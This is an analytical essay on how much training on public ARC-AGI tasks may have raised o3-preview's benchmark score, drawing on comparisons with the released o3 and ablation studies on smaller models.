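The general models' scores come from the semi-private set and the competition scores from the private set, while ARC Prize doesn't specify the set for brute-force search. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little. The bottom row is also uncertain, because ARC Prize labelled o3 as "tuned" but not o1 or GPT-4o, and their pretraining data may have included ARC tasks from GitHub.

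The commenters' reply is sound for the comparison in the top row. A competitor who built a program for ARC and trained it on ARC has little reason to object that o3-preview trained on 300 of the same tasks. In that comparison, o3-preview's generality counts in its favour, although it also had much more computation available than a competition entry.

The forum author's objection concerns the left column, and it is valid there. The score rose by 75.7 − 32 = 43.7 percentage points from the best o1 result to o3-preview's low-compute run. Some of this gain came from a better model and some may have come from the ARC training, but how much each contributed can't be determined from this difference alone. The two runs may also have used different amounts of computation.

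Brute-force search shows that a system can be well prepared for ARC without any training. ARC Prize's guide describes solvers whose developers write a small programming language with operations that recur in ARC tasks, such as rotating or mirroring a grid. The program then tries combinations of them until one fits the demonstrations. By choosing these operations, the developer has put knowledge of ARC into the program by hand. The comparison between o3 and o1 is still uneven, though, because as far as anyone knows o1 was neither trained on ARC tasks nor given hand-written knowledge of them.

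The author also noticed that although competition entries had beaten o1 on ARC, nobody concluded that they were more intelligent than o1. Readers understood that ARC was a different sort of test for a program built for one kind of puzzle than for a general model. o3 was a general model whose name placed it directly after o1, so they naturally read its score the same way as o1's. The training could therefore mislead people about o3, even though the competition entries had been trained much more heavily without misleading anyone.

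In its announcement, ARC Prize compared o3 with earlier models, from GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 to GPT-4o at 5% in 2024, and wrote that the improvement "proves that architecture is everything". The scores could not prove that the architecture was responsible for the whole improvement without a test of a version of o3 that had not been trained on ARC tasks.

A weaker version of the foundation's claim is more plausible. According to its guide, language models scored below 5% when developers only prompted them with ARC tasks, and about 10% after fine-tuning on millions of synthetic ones. Practice alone had done little for earlier models, so o3-preview must have had some further advantage to reach 75.7%. But a model that can reason at length may learn much more from 300 tasks than those models learned from millions.

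One commenter objected that almost every advance in machine learning involves new data and a changed algorithm, so a caveat for o3 would require one for everything. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out which system solves the most ARC puzzles. It is less convincing if the aim is to measure general ability, as the benchmark's makers intend, because then it matters how the system acquired its skill. The forum author suggested distinguishing a model's score without any human-written examples of the problems from its score after using them.

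The author also guessed that training on ARC data accounted for most of o3's score, reasoning that OpenAI would have published the score of a version without that training if it had been as good. Cost can't explain the omission, since the foundation says the 6-sample run on the semi-private set cost $2,680. But OpenAI may not have had an otherwise identical model without the ARC training. The missing result is a reason to be cautious about o3's score, but it doesn't show that the training produced most of it.

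There was little disagreement about the need for scores from o3 without the ARC training. Marcus reported that the scientist Adan Becerra had called for them, and that Chollet, who had defended OpenAI's use of the training set, publicly agreed.

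## What comparing o3's scores reveals about the effect of the training

To measure the effect of the ARC training, OpenAI could train two copies of o3-preview in the same way, but leave the 300 ARC tasks out of one copy's training. ARC Prize would then test both on the semi-private set with the same amount of computation, and any difference in score beyond chance would be the effect of the ARC tasks. As of December 2024, ARC Prize had not run this test, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published such a result since.

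The nearest substitute is the foundation's April 2025 test of the released o3, which OpenAI said it had not directly trained on ARC.

### The April 2025 test

The foundation tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, at three reasoning settings. The low setting favours speed and short chains of reasoning, and the high setting encourages long ones. These are the results on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1:

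| Model and setting | Tasks returned | Score | Possible score with all tasks returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low | No shortfall reported | 41% | 41% |
| o3, medium | 93 | 53% | 53% to 60% |
| o3, high | 37 | None; 82% of returned tasks correct | about 30% to 93% |
| o4-mini, low | No shortfall reported | 21% | 21% |
| o4-mini, medium | No shortfall reported | 42% | 42% |

At the medium setting, ARC Prize counted the seven missing tasks as wrong. If o3 had solved all seven, its score would have been 60% instead of 53%.

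At the high setting, o3 solved about 30 tasks (82% of 37). Its full score would have been 30% if it had failed the other 63 tasks and 93% if it had solved them all. The top of this range is unlikely, because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and models using less computation also tended to fail the tasks that timed out. The foundation treated the 82% as an upper bound at best and kept the result off its leaderboard.

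The ARC Prize foundation evidently got a usable result later. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, a saved copy of the leaderboard from March 2026, lists o3 at the high setting as well as o3-Pro, a version that uses more computation. That later result is a better basis for comparison than the 37 tasks from April. It may not cover every task, though, because the foundation marks missing outputs as incorrect, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

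The drop from o3-preview is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a 53% score is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 100), or about 5.0 percentage points. The gap to o3-preview's low-compute score is 75.7 − 53 = 22.7 points, with a standard error of √(4.3² + 5.0²) ≈ 6.6 points, assuming the two results are independent. If the released o3 had reached 60%, the gap would still have been 15.7 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this because both models attempted the same 100 tasks.

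*OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, The Decoder's news report on the April test, puts o3-preview's 76% and 88% next to the released model's 41% and 53%. The first score in each pair is labelled "low", but the label meant different things in the two tests. In December, low compute meant 6 samples per task, each about 56,000 tokens long. In April, "low" was a product setting that shortened the reasoning. The 35-point difference between the two "low" scores therefore reflects both a change of model and a change in how much the model could reason.

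### Five differences and one gap

The foundation listed five differences between the two models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the released o3 was smaller overall and had a different architecture.

| The released o3 compared with o3-preview | Probable effect on the ARC score |
|---|---|
| Different model, reportedly smaller | Lower if size matters; the effect of the architecture is unknown |
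| Accepts images as well as text | Unclear, since the foundation presented the grids as text |
| Less computation available during the test | Lower |
| No direct training on ARC tasks | Lower, by an unknown amount |
| Fine-tuned for chat and products | Could go either way |

Several of these changes would lower the score, and the test measured only their combined effect. OpenAI or the foundation would have to make the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each.

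The 22.7-point gap between the two versions of o3 is weak evidence of the training's effect, because computation alone could produce a gap about this large. In the April test, o4-mini's score rose 21 points, from 21% to 42%, when the foundation changed its setting from low to medium, which made the model reason for longer but didn't change what it had trained on.

The December results suggest a smaller effect, at least for the number of samples. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 (about 7.4 doublings) added 11.8 points, or 1.6 per doubling. At that rate, going from 6 samples down to 1 would lower the score by only about 4 points. This is probably an underestimate, since the first few samples usually help more than later ones. It also leaves out any loss from shorter chains of reasoning.

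The missing ARC training could also account for the whole gap, or more. For example, if OpenAI's work between December and April had raised the score by 10 points and leaving out the ARC tasks had lowered it by 33, the net drop would be 23 points, about what the foundation measured.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) mention the discrepancy in a footnote to *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and write that the reasons for it "are not known". The foundation lists several plausible causes, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributed.

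### What the released o3 achieved without direct ARC training

A comparison with o1 supports the opposite inference, that o3 would have been much better at these puzzles even without training on the public set. The best o1 result on the semi-private set was 32%, while the released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. The 21-point gain is about three standard errors, and the foundation wrote that scaling up earlier models could not easily explain it.

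This makes it hard to defend the guess in *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* that most of o3-preview's score came from ARC data. If o3-preview would have scored at least 53% without the 300 tasks, they added at most 22.7 of the 75.7 points in its low-compute score, or 30%. That assumption is plausible because o3-preview was reportedly larger and had more computation available, but it could be wrong if OpenAI improved o3 a great deal before April, or if the released model had learned much of the same material from copies of ARC on the web.

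Under the same assumption, the ARC training could account for up to about half of o3-preview's advance over o1 (22.7 of the 43.7 points, or 52%). The training matters little to whether o3-preview could solve ARC puzzles at all, but it matters far more when the jump from o1 is used to measure how fast general reasoning was improving.

Scores from later general models don't settle the question either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% on the semi-private set, well above both versions of o3. But the public tasks had been online for years by then, so a newer model's high score doesn't show what a model can do without ARC training.

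The released o3 had no direct practice on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 53% on it, but it scored only 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at the low setting and 2.9% at medium. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, ARChitects, a 2024 competition entry built for ARC, fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Models with and without ARC training both scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, so the drop is not evidence of what training did for o3-preview.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores can't be used to rank these systems either. The benchmark's makers generally disregard scores below 5%, which can result from partial patterns that happen to fit. A score of 2.9% on 120 tasks means three or four solved. In December 2024 the foundation predicted that ARC-AGI-2 could reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, but that forecast was about o3-preview, which the April test did not include.

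### Marcus's claim about replication

In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Gary Marcus took the April test as evidence that the December result was unreliable. He cited Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, who said that repeated timeouts at the high setting had left fewer than half of the tasks with any result. The attempt used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

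The foundation's April test used a different model and less computation than the December test, so it doesn't show that the December result failed to replicate. The timeouts don't contradict that result either, because they are missing answers. Depending on what those answers would have been, the April score could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, a range that includes December's 75.7%.

Marcus's complaint about the name is better founded. OpenAI presented one model as o3 in December and sold another as o3 in April, and people who had watched the livestream could reasonably expect to get the model they had seen. The foundation ran the December test itself, so the score doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. But OpenAI never released o3-preview, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The result is therefore unreplicated, which is a weakness, but no attempt to replicate it has failed.

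Marcus also thought the released o3 might be no better than an earlier system from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, if the measures were the same. He put o3 at 56%, slightly above the 53% that the foundation published, and the MIT system at 61%. The measures were almost certainly different. Chollet and colleagues list the MIT system, under the name of its first author Akyürek, at 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set. The released o3 did better on the semi-private set, scoring 53%.

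### Differences between public and semi-private scores

Another way to look for the effect of training is to compare a system's public and semi-private scores, as the foundation does to detect overfitting. The table adds o3-preview to the final 2024 results that Chollet and colleagues published.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (MIT) | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
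| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |

o3-preview's differences are ordinary. The standard error of the 7.1-point difference is about 4.7 points, so chance and the easier public tasks could explain all of it. Only the MIT system exceeded the foundation's 10-point tolerance.

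The comparison makes it unlikely that OpenAI trained o3-preview on half of the public evaluation tasks and that the model learned to solve them all. If both were true, its overall score of 82.8% would mean that it solved only 65.6% of the other half. That is 10 points below its semi-private score, although the foundation describes the public tasks as easier. The scores can't exclude a weaker effect of such training or measure the benefit of the 300 training tasks.

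Test conditions can also produce a gap between scores that could be mistaken for overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, then the highest verified result. Land found that the rule against providers retaining data lowered the system's accuracy compared with the public run.

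The comparison also assumes that the model had not already seen the semi-private tasks. OpenAI's servers had processed them in earlier tests of GPT-4o and o1-preview. Both *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the foundation's paper on a later benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), mention the risk that such tests leak the tasks.

A company that kept the prompts would have the demonstrations and the test inputs but not the correct outputs, which people could work out by hand without much difficulty. Volunteers in *H-ARC* spent 6 minutes 39 seconds on an average evaluation task, and at that rate one person could work through 100 tasks in about 11 hours.

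The April test is evidence against such a leak. By then, OpenAI's servers had processed the semi-private tasks several more times, including during o3-preview's test, but the released o3 scored only 53%. If OpenAI had been training on retained tasks, the later model should have benefited too, unless the company removed those tasks along with the other ARC data. A leak remains possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence of one, and it isn't needed to explain o3-preview's scores.

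### How o3 solved similar puzzles

Scores can't show how a model arrived at its answers, so Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule they had used as well as give the output grid. They tested the models on the 480 test grids in ConceptARC, a collection of ARC-style puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers then judged by hand whether each stated rule captured the intended concept.

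At the medium setting, with the grids presented as text, the released o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. When it could also run Python code, it got 75.6% right, but about 28% of those correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. The figure for people was 8%, although the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

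In one puzzle, the solver has to extract a shape laid over a background pattern, which is roughly how a human participant described the task. o3 instead looked for the one colour that appeared in neither the first row nor the first column, and cropped the grid around it. This works for all three demonstrations but would fail on a grid where the shape touches the top edge. In other puzzles, o3 used the digits that stand for colours, for example by letting the colour with the higher number overwrite the other. The digits are arbitrary labels, so such a rule works only by coincidence.

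Because of these shortcuts, a correct grid may not prove that o3 grasped the concept. The shortcuts don't show what the ARC training did, because the researchers tested the released o3 and had no access to o3-preview. The rules o3 stated may also differ from what it actually did, though they matched its grids in 98% of the text cases the researchers could judge.

Recent models may also have trained on ConceptARC, since its puzzles have been public since 2023, as Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) note in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, and tested only models that have publicly available weights or were trained from scratch. The best model solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Models evidently often find a rule that works for some inputs and fails for others, which a benchmark with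 one or two test inputs per puzzle can easily miss. They also found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, so the models had learned more than surface patterns.

Beger and colleagues later tested more directly for familiarity with ARC. They took the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which left the puzzles logically the same, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks. Alternatively, language models may handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation for reasons unrelated to ARC.

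If replacing the digits in the same way lowered o3-preview's accuracy far more than the released o3's, the ARC training would be a likely reason. OpenAI would have to run that test itself or give someone access to o3-preview.

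## Experiments that measure the effect of training on a benchmark's public tasks

Researchers without access to o3-preview have studied how training on a benchmark's public tasks affects scores, using models they can train themselves. They usually run an ablation, training a model with and without one ingredient and comparing the scores. Most of the ARC experiments use models far smaller than any commercial language model, so their results can't be applied directly to o3. But they show what a model can learn from a public training set and when it can do well without one.

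### Training during the test

Small ARC models are often trained on public tasks beforehand, as o3-preview was, and then trained further during the test on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle they are about to solve. This second step, called test-time training, is legitimate because every puzzle comes with its demonstrations and the model never trains on the answer to the test input. Measuring how much a small model benefits from the public training set therefore requires separating that benefit from the benefit of test-time training. OpenAI has not said that o3-preview used test-time training.

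Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) described the MIT system that Marcus compared with o3 in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They first fine-tuned Llama language models on synthetic puzzles, including new program-generated examples of the 400 public training tasks. Then, for each test puzzle, they hid the output of one demonstration and trained the model to predict it from the others. They repeated this with each demonstration and with rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, for up to 250 exercises per puzzle. In this stage they trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, with a separate one for each puzzle.

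A one-billion-parameter model solved 5 of 80 sampled public evaluation tasks without test-time training and 29 with it. (The paper gives these figures as percentages in one place, but its appendix counts 29 tasks.) On all 400 evaluation tasks, test-time training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%.

Both scores in each pair come from a model already trained on ARC-like puzzles, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that training helped. It does show that these models did far better after they were also trained on the puzzle they had to solve. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, reports a similar result on the private set. They started with a model pretrained on ARC and increased its accuracy 2.6-fold by having it solve altered copies of each puzzle and vote on the answer. Test-time training increased it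 a further threefold.

A reasoning model may get a similar benefit without changing its weights. o3-preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, enough to propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another. If it did this, much of its score would have come from reasoning about the test puzzle itself, and the 300 training tasks would have helped mainly by making that reasoning more productive.

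### Learning from one puzzle at a time

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes the most extreme experiment, in which a network trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. The network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights, which start from random values for every puzzle. It solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues gave the work third place among the ARC Prize paper awards for 2025.

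CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle. The network turns random noise into a full set of grids, including the missing output, and training adjusts both the network and the noise to reduce a total cost:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term measures how much information about this particular puzzle the noise must carry, and the second measures how badly the network reproduces the grids it was given. The missing output does not count towards the second term, so the network can fill it in any way. Liao and Gu rely on the principle that a short description accounting for all the known grids will usually also fill in the unknown one correctly.

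In one puzzle, the solver must colour a set of boxes according to whether they lie at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 training steps, CompressARC's answer contained the lines that separate the boxes, as in the demonstrations. After 200 steps, CompressARC filled the spaces between the lines with blobs of colour, and after 350 it had mostly matched the colours to the directions.

This is good evidence that a system can solve some ARC puzzles without training on any others, but weaker evidence that it can do so without preparation. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that it treats colours as interchangeable and handles a rotated puzzle the same way as the original, and they gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to improve this design. An ordinary image-processing network that they trained on each puzzle in the same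 way solved only 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. The training set therefore contributed to CompressARC's score through the network's design rather than its weights. o3-preview had no such design, so it had to get any comparable knowledge of grids from its training data or work it out during the test.

CompressARC also scored 34.75% on the public training set, 14.75 points above its score on the evaluation set, although it had trained on neither beforehand. Human volunteers also found the training tasks easier. Part of the difference may be because Liao and Gu designed the network with the training puzzles in mind.

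### Removing the ARC training set

The foundation ran an ablation much closer to the one missing for o3. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights that reportedly scored 41% on the public evaluation set. Commentators attributed the result to the model's brain-inspired design. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported 32% on the semi-private set, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model. The foundation then tested which parts of the method affected performance.

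Sapient had trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC, and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which it would be tested. When the foundation trained the model on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs alone, the score fell from 41% to 31%. With 400 tasks, a 10-point difference is about three standard errors, so the removed tasks probably helped, but the model still achieved about three quarters of its original score without them.

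ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns the particular puzzles it will be tested on, which makes it a form of test-time training. HRM's input format supports this. HRM receives an input grid and the puzzle's identification number, but not the demonstrations, so it must have learned the puzzle's rule during training and can't attempt a puzzle whose number is new to it. o3-preview, by contrast, received the demonstrations in its prompt and could attempt any new puzzle immediately.

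The foundation's experiment also didn't remove all practice on other puzzles, because HRM still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together. The foundation didn't have time to train HRM separately on each task, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's, which it gave as 21%.

A later experiment on a related model gave a result close to that guess. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) tested two models in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. TRM is a simplified relative of HRM with 7 million weights, and VARC is a model with 18 million weights that treats the grids as images. They trained both models on each evaluation puzzle separately. In some runs the model had first trained on the 400 public training tasks, and in others it started from random weights. TRM solved at most 19.6% of the puzzles when it started from random weights.

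They also varied the amount of test-time training. The table gives the scores on the public evaluation set, with the best of four pretraining settings in the fourth column. "Copies" include the original puzzle and altered versions of it, and "examples shown" is the total for a puzzle with three demonstrations.

| Model | Test-time training | No ARC pretraining | Best with ARC pretraining | Gain in points |
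|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 51 copies, 15,300 examples shown | 2.4% | 31.9% | 29.5 |
| TRM | 1,001 copies, 15,300 examples shown | 1.9% | 32.3% | 30.4 |
| TRM | 51 copies, 300,300 examples shown | 10.4% | 35.1% | 24.8 |
| TRM | 1,001 copies, 300,300 examples shown | 19.6% | 37.5% | 17.9 |
| VARC | 51 copies, 15,300 examples shown | 26.1% | 34.9% | 8.8 |
| VARC | 1,001 copies, 15,300 examples shown | 16.1% | 33.1% | 17.0 |
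| VARC | 51 copies, 300,300 examples shown | 34.4% | 40.0% | 5.6 |
| VARC | 1,001 copies, 300,300 examples shown | 35.5% | 39.3% | 3.8 |

Taking the best of four settings somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, and each score comes from a single run, so VARC's gains of 4 to 6 points could be partly luck. Pretraining on the ARC tasks lowered VARC's score in 3 of 16 comparisons. It raised TRM's score in all 16, with gains far too large to be chance.

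Training on the same 400 tasks thus raised scores by about 4 to 30 points, depending on the model and how much it trained for each test puzzle. Both models gained less from the 400 tasks when they had more examples to train on during the test. If reasoning at length has a similar effect, o3-preview's high-compute run would have depended less on its ARC training than the low-compute run did. This is only an analogy, because o3-preview used its computation to write text, while these models used theirs to change their weights.

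Removing the training set lowered HRM's score by 10 points when the model could still train on hundreds of other evaluation puzzles. It lowered TRM's score by about 18 points, at best, when nothing else was available. The models are not identical, but this difference is what one would expect if the value of a training set depends on whether the model can learn the same things elsewhere.

These experiments also show that a developer can make many training examples from a small public set. The 400 training tasks contain 1,302 demonstration pairs. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained their models on at least 40 million examples made from these pairs, or about 30,700 per pair. Tripling the number of examples improved VARC in only four of eight comparisons.

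### Adding training sets to larger language models

None of these networks had general knowledge before they trained on ARC. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a more comparable experiment on language models. Meta's researchers took pretrained models of two sizes and included the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks in annealing, the last phase of pretraining, when training steps change the weights less and less. The benchmarks were GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and MATH, which consists of harder competition problems. The researchers then tested the models on other problems from both benchmarks.

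The model with 8 billion weights improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the improvements for the model with 405 billion weights were negligible. The researchers inferred that their largest model reasoned well enough that it didn't need examples from the specific benchmark.

This experiment is the best support for the view that training on 300 of the public tasks made little difference to o3-preview. o3-preview was also a large model, and OpenAI had trained it to reason at length, which Meta had not done with the models it tested. If practice on a benchmark's training set mainly makes up for a lack of general skill, o3-preview should have needed it even less.

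But mathematics problems are a poor substitute for ARC in one respect. The web is full of worked mathematics, so a large model has seen the format and methods many times before anyone adds a training set. ARC grids are much rarer. GPT-4o, also a large general model, scored 5% on the semi-private set. Its size and broad training were evidently not enough for ARC, whereas the 405-billion-weight Llama already had what it needed for GSM8K. A very strong model also has less room to improve on school mathematics, which would make any benefit from a training set look small. ARC left more room, since even the released o3 failed nearly half of the puzzles.

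Meta's result also matters for comparisons between models. If the small Llama were tested with the added training sets and the large one without them, the gap between their scores would be smaller than if neither had trained on those sets. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a 2024 paper by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, describes the general problem. The comparison between o1 and o3-preview has this flaw, and Meta's experiment suggests that subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct it, because the same training can raise one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

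### Reinforcement learning with very little data

Meta added its examples as text to predict. OpenAI more likely used the ARC tasks in reinforcement learning, where a few problems can have surprisingly large effects. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) studied training on a single problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem could improve a language model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several disciplines worked better than any naturally occurring one, and training on it alone beat training on larger datasets.

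A model can't learn chemistry from one mathematics problem, so it must already have had the relevant knowledge. The training must have made it more likely to use that knowledge well, for instance by reasoning step by step before answering. Training on 300 ARC tasks would therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour.

It is less clear that they would have done so in o3-preview. In experiments with one example, the model still has a lot of undeveloped ability for the training to draw out. OpenAI had presumably already drawn out o3-preview's general reasoning by training it on many mathematics and programming problems, in which case the 300 tasks could add only what those problems had not taught.

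Shao and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a model can improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded.

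Random rewards can't teach a model which methods work, so most of this gain must have some other source. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far a single update can change the model, and this limit may happen to strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code seems to help it with mathematics.
- Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, while a Llama model of similar size completed 3.8%.
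- Stronger models may benefit from random rewards in general. On this account, the effect of the limit on updates is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family.

These explanations come from experiments with different prompts, models and settings, and the dispute is unresolved. The contamination figures deserve the most weight here because the gains largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Llama and OLMo 2 (an open model from a different developer) also improved little or got worse in the original experiment.

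The prompt may account for part of the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some of these experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details. If a model is first tested with an unfamiliar prompt, its score understates its ability, and almost any training that gets it used to the prompt will look like an improvement in reasoning.

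*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the instruction more directly. A version of OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contained no problem to solve. In one condition the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and in the other they stood alone. Accuracy after 500 training steps differed sharply between the two. An instruction can apparently prompt useful behaviour that training then reinforces, even when there is no correct answer to reward.

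If OpenAI had published o3-preview's scores from before and after the ARC training, a large rise would have shown that the training mattered. These results suggest it would not have shown that the model had become better at working out rules, because the model might only have become used to the grids. Contamination of the kind found in Qwen is a less likely explanation for o3-preview's score, because the semi-private tasks were not online.

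A closer test would apply reinforcement learning to a language model with and without the public ARC tasks, then score both versions on hidden ones. Such experiments are hard to find, even in 2026. *JaxARC* (2026) provides fast software for reinforcement learning on ARC, but the software is a simulated environment in which a program builds its answer step by step. *JaxARC* says that a lack of such software had held the research back. *DiARC* (2026) does train language models, teaching them to distinguish good answers from bad ones with puzzles generated from the 400 training tasks, but this again mixes the effect of the tasks with the effect of a new training method.

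### Learning the format or learning the rules

Training on a benchmark's public tasks can raise a solver's score in two ways. The solver can learn the format and a general approach, such as reading rows of digits as pictures and looking for objects in them. It can also learn rules, or parts of rules, that recur in new combinations, such as extending a line until it hits an obstacle. Having learned these parts, it has less to work out on a new task.

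As the training set grows, the benefit of learning the format should level off early, because a model should need only a fairly small number of tasks to learn it. The benefit of learning rules should keep growing as long as new tasks contain new rules, and it should be largest on test puzzles that share operations with the training tasks.

The experiments with one example or random rewards are clear evidence that training teaches format and approach, since neither kind of training could have taught a model many new rules. The comparison between TRM and VARC is consistent with this. VARC, which is designed to treat a grid as an image, gained much less from the training set than TRM did, perhaps because TRM first had to learn how grids work. But the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

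Akyürek and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with and without extra puzzles from 6,426 generator programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. After test-time training, the model fine-tuned without these puzzles did better, so adding more rules did not help in this case. However, some of the generated puzzles had no rule that the researchers could make out.

HRM provides the clearest evidence that models learn rules as well as the format. When the foundation removed 560 tasks from HRM's training data, the model still trained on the demonstrations of 400 others in the same format, so it could still learn what a grid looks like and how to answer. It lost 10 points, which is hard to attribute to the format. The removed tasks must have taught it something about the content of the puzzles, or at least given it more varied practice.

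VARC's published score suggests the same. Its developers reported 54.5% after pretraining it with about 400,000 generated examples of the 400 training tasks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck instead used only altered copies of the original demonstrations, and their best score was 40.0%. The two training procedures differed in other ways, but both showed the model tens of millions of examples in the right format, so the extra benefit probably came from seeing each rule applied to many different grids.

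Most of whatever o3-preview gained seems more likely to have come from learning the format and how to approach the puzzles than from learning particular operations. It had far more general skill than these small networks, and 300 tasks can cover only some of the operations in the hidden set. But this is an inference from experiments on quite different models. OpenAI could check it by training copies of o3-preview on 10, 100 and 300 ARC tasks and testing them on hidden ones. If the score levelled off after the first few dozen tasks, it would mean the model had mainly needed to get used to the puzzles.

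What the training taught would affect which of the two o3 scores better measures reasoning. If it mostly taught the format, a model without that training is at a disadvantage that has little to do with reasoning, so the released o3's 53% may understate its ability. If it taught many reusable rules, o3-preview's 75.7% partly reflects the hidden tasks' similarity to the 300 it was trained on.

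## How the ARC Prize Foundation responded in its later tests

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation considered it acceptable that o3 had been trained on the public set. It labelled the model "tuned" and scored it on unpublished tasks to keep the result meaningful. By January 2026, the foundation had concluded that hiding the test tasks was no longer enough to keep scores meaningful. Two months later, it released ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden tasks are designed to differ from the public ones.

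### ARC-AGI-2 kept the public training tasks

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement. It again published tasks for developers to train on, increasing the number from 400 to 1,000, according to its dataset table for *ARC-AGI-2*. It also published 120 evaluation tasks and kept two hidden sets of 120 tasks each.

According to *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), 767 of the 1,000 training tasks came from ARC-AGI-1, which leaves 233 new ones. Six of the 120 public evaluation tasks also came from ARC-AGI-1. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described the training set as 400 tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1, but this appears to be a mistake, since the foundation's own dataset table lists 1,000.

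ARC-AGI-1 had only 400 training tasks, so if all 767 tasks were already public, the rest came from its public evaluation set, which the foundation had asked developers to keep out of their systems. A laboratory that trains on the ARC-AGI-2 set, as the foundation invites it to, would then be training on at least 367 of the 400 evaluation tasks, about 92%. Its score on those tasks would be weak evidence of how well its system solves unseen puzzles, even though the laboratory broke no rule.

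The larger change was to the evaluation sets. The ARC-AGI-1 sets had differed in difficulty, which made scores on them hard to compare, so the foundation tested candidate tasks on more than 400 people. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by at most one percentage point. It expected an AI system's scores on the three sets to be just as close, unless the system had overfitted.

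The foundation did not calibrate the training set in this way. Ronan McGovern, who entered the 2025 competition's paper track, noted in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) that systems score almost the same on the 120 public evaluation tasks as on the semi-private set, while scores on the 1,000 training tasks do not closely track scores on either of those sets.

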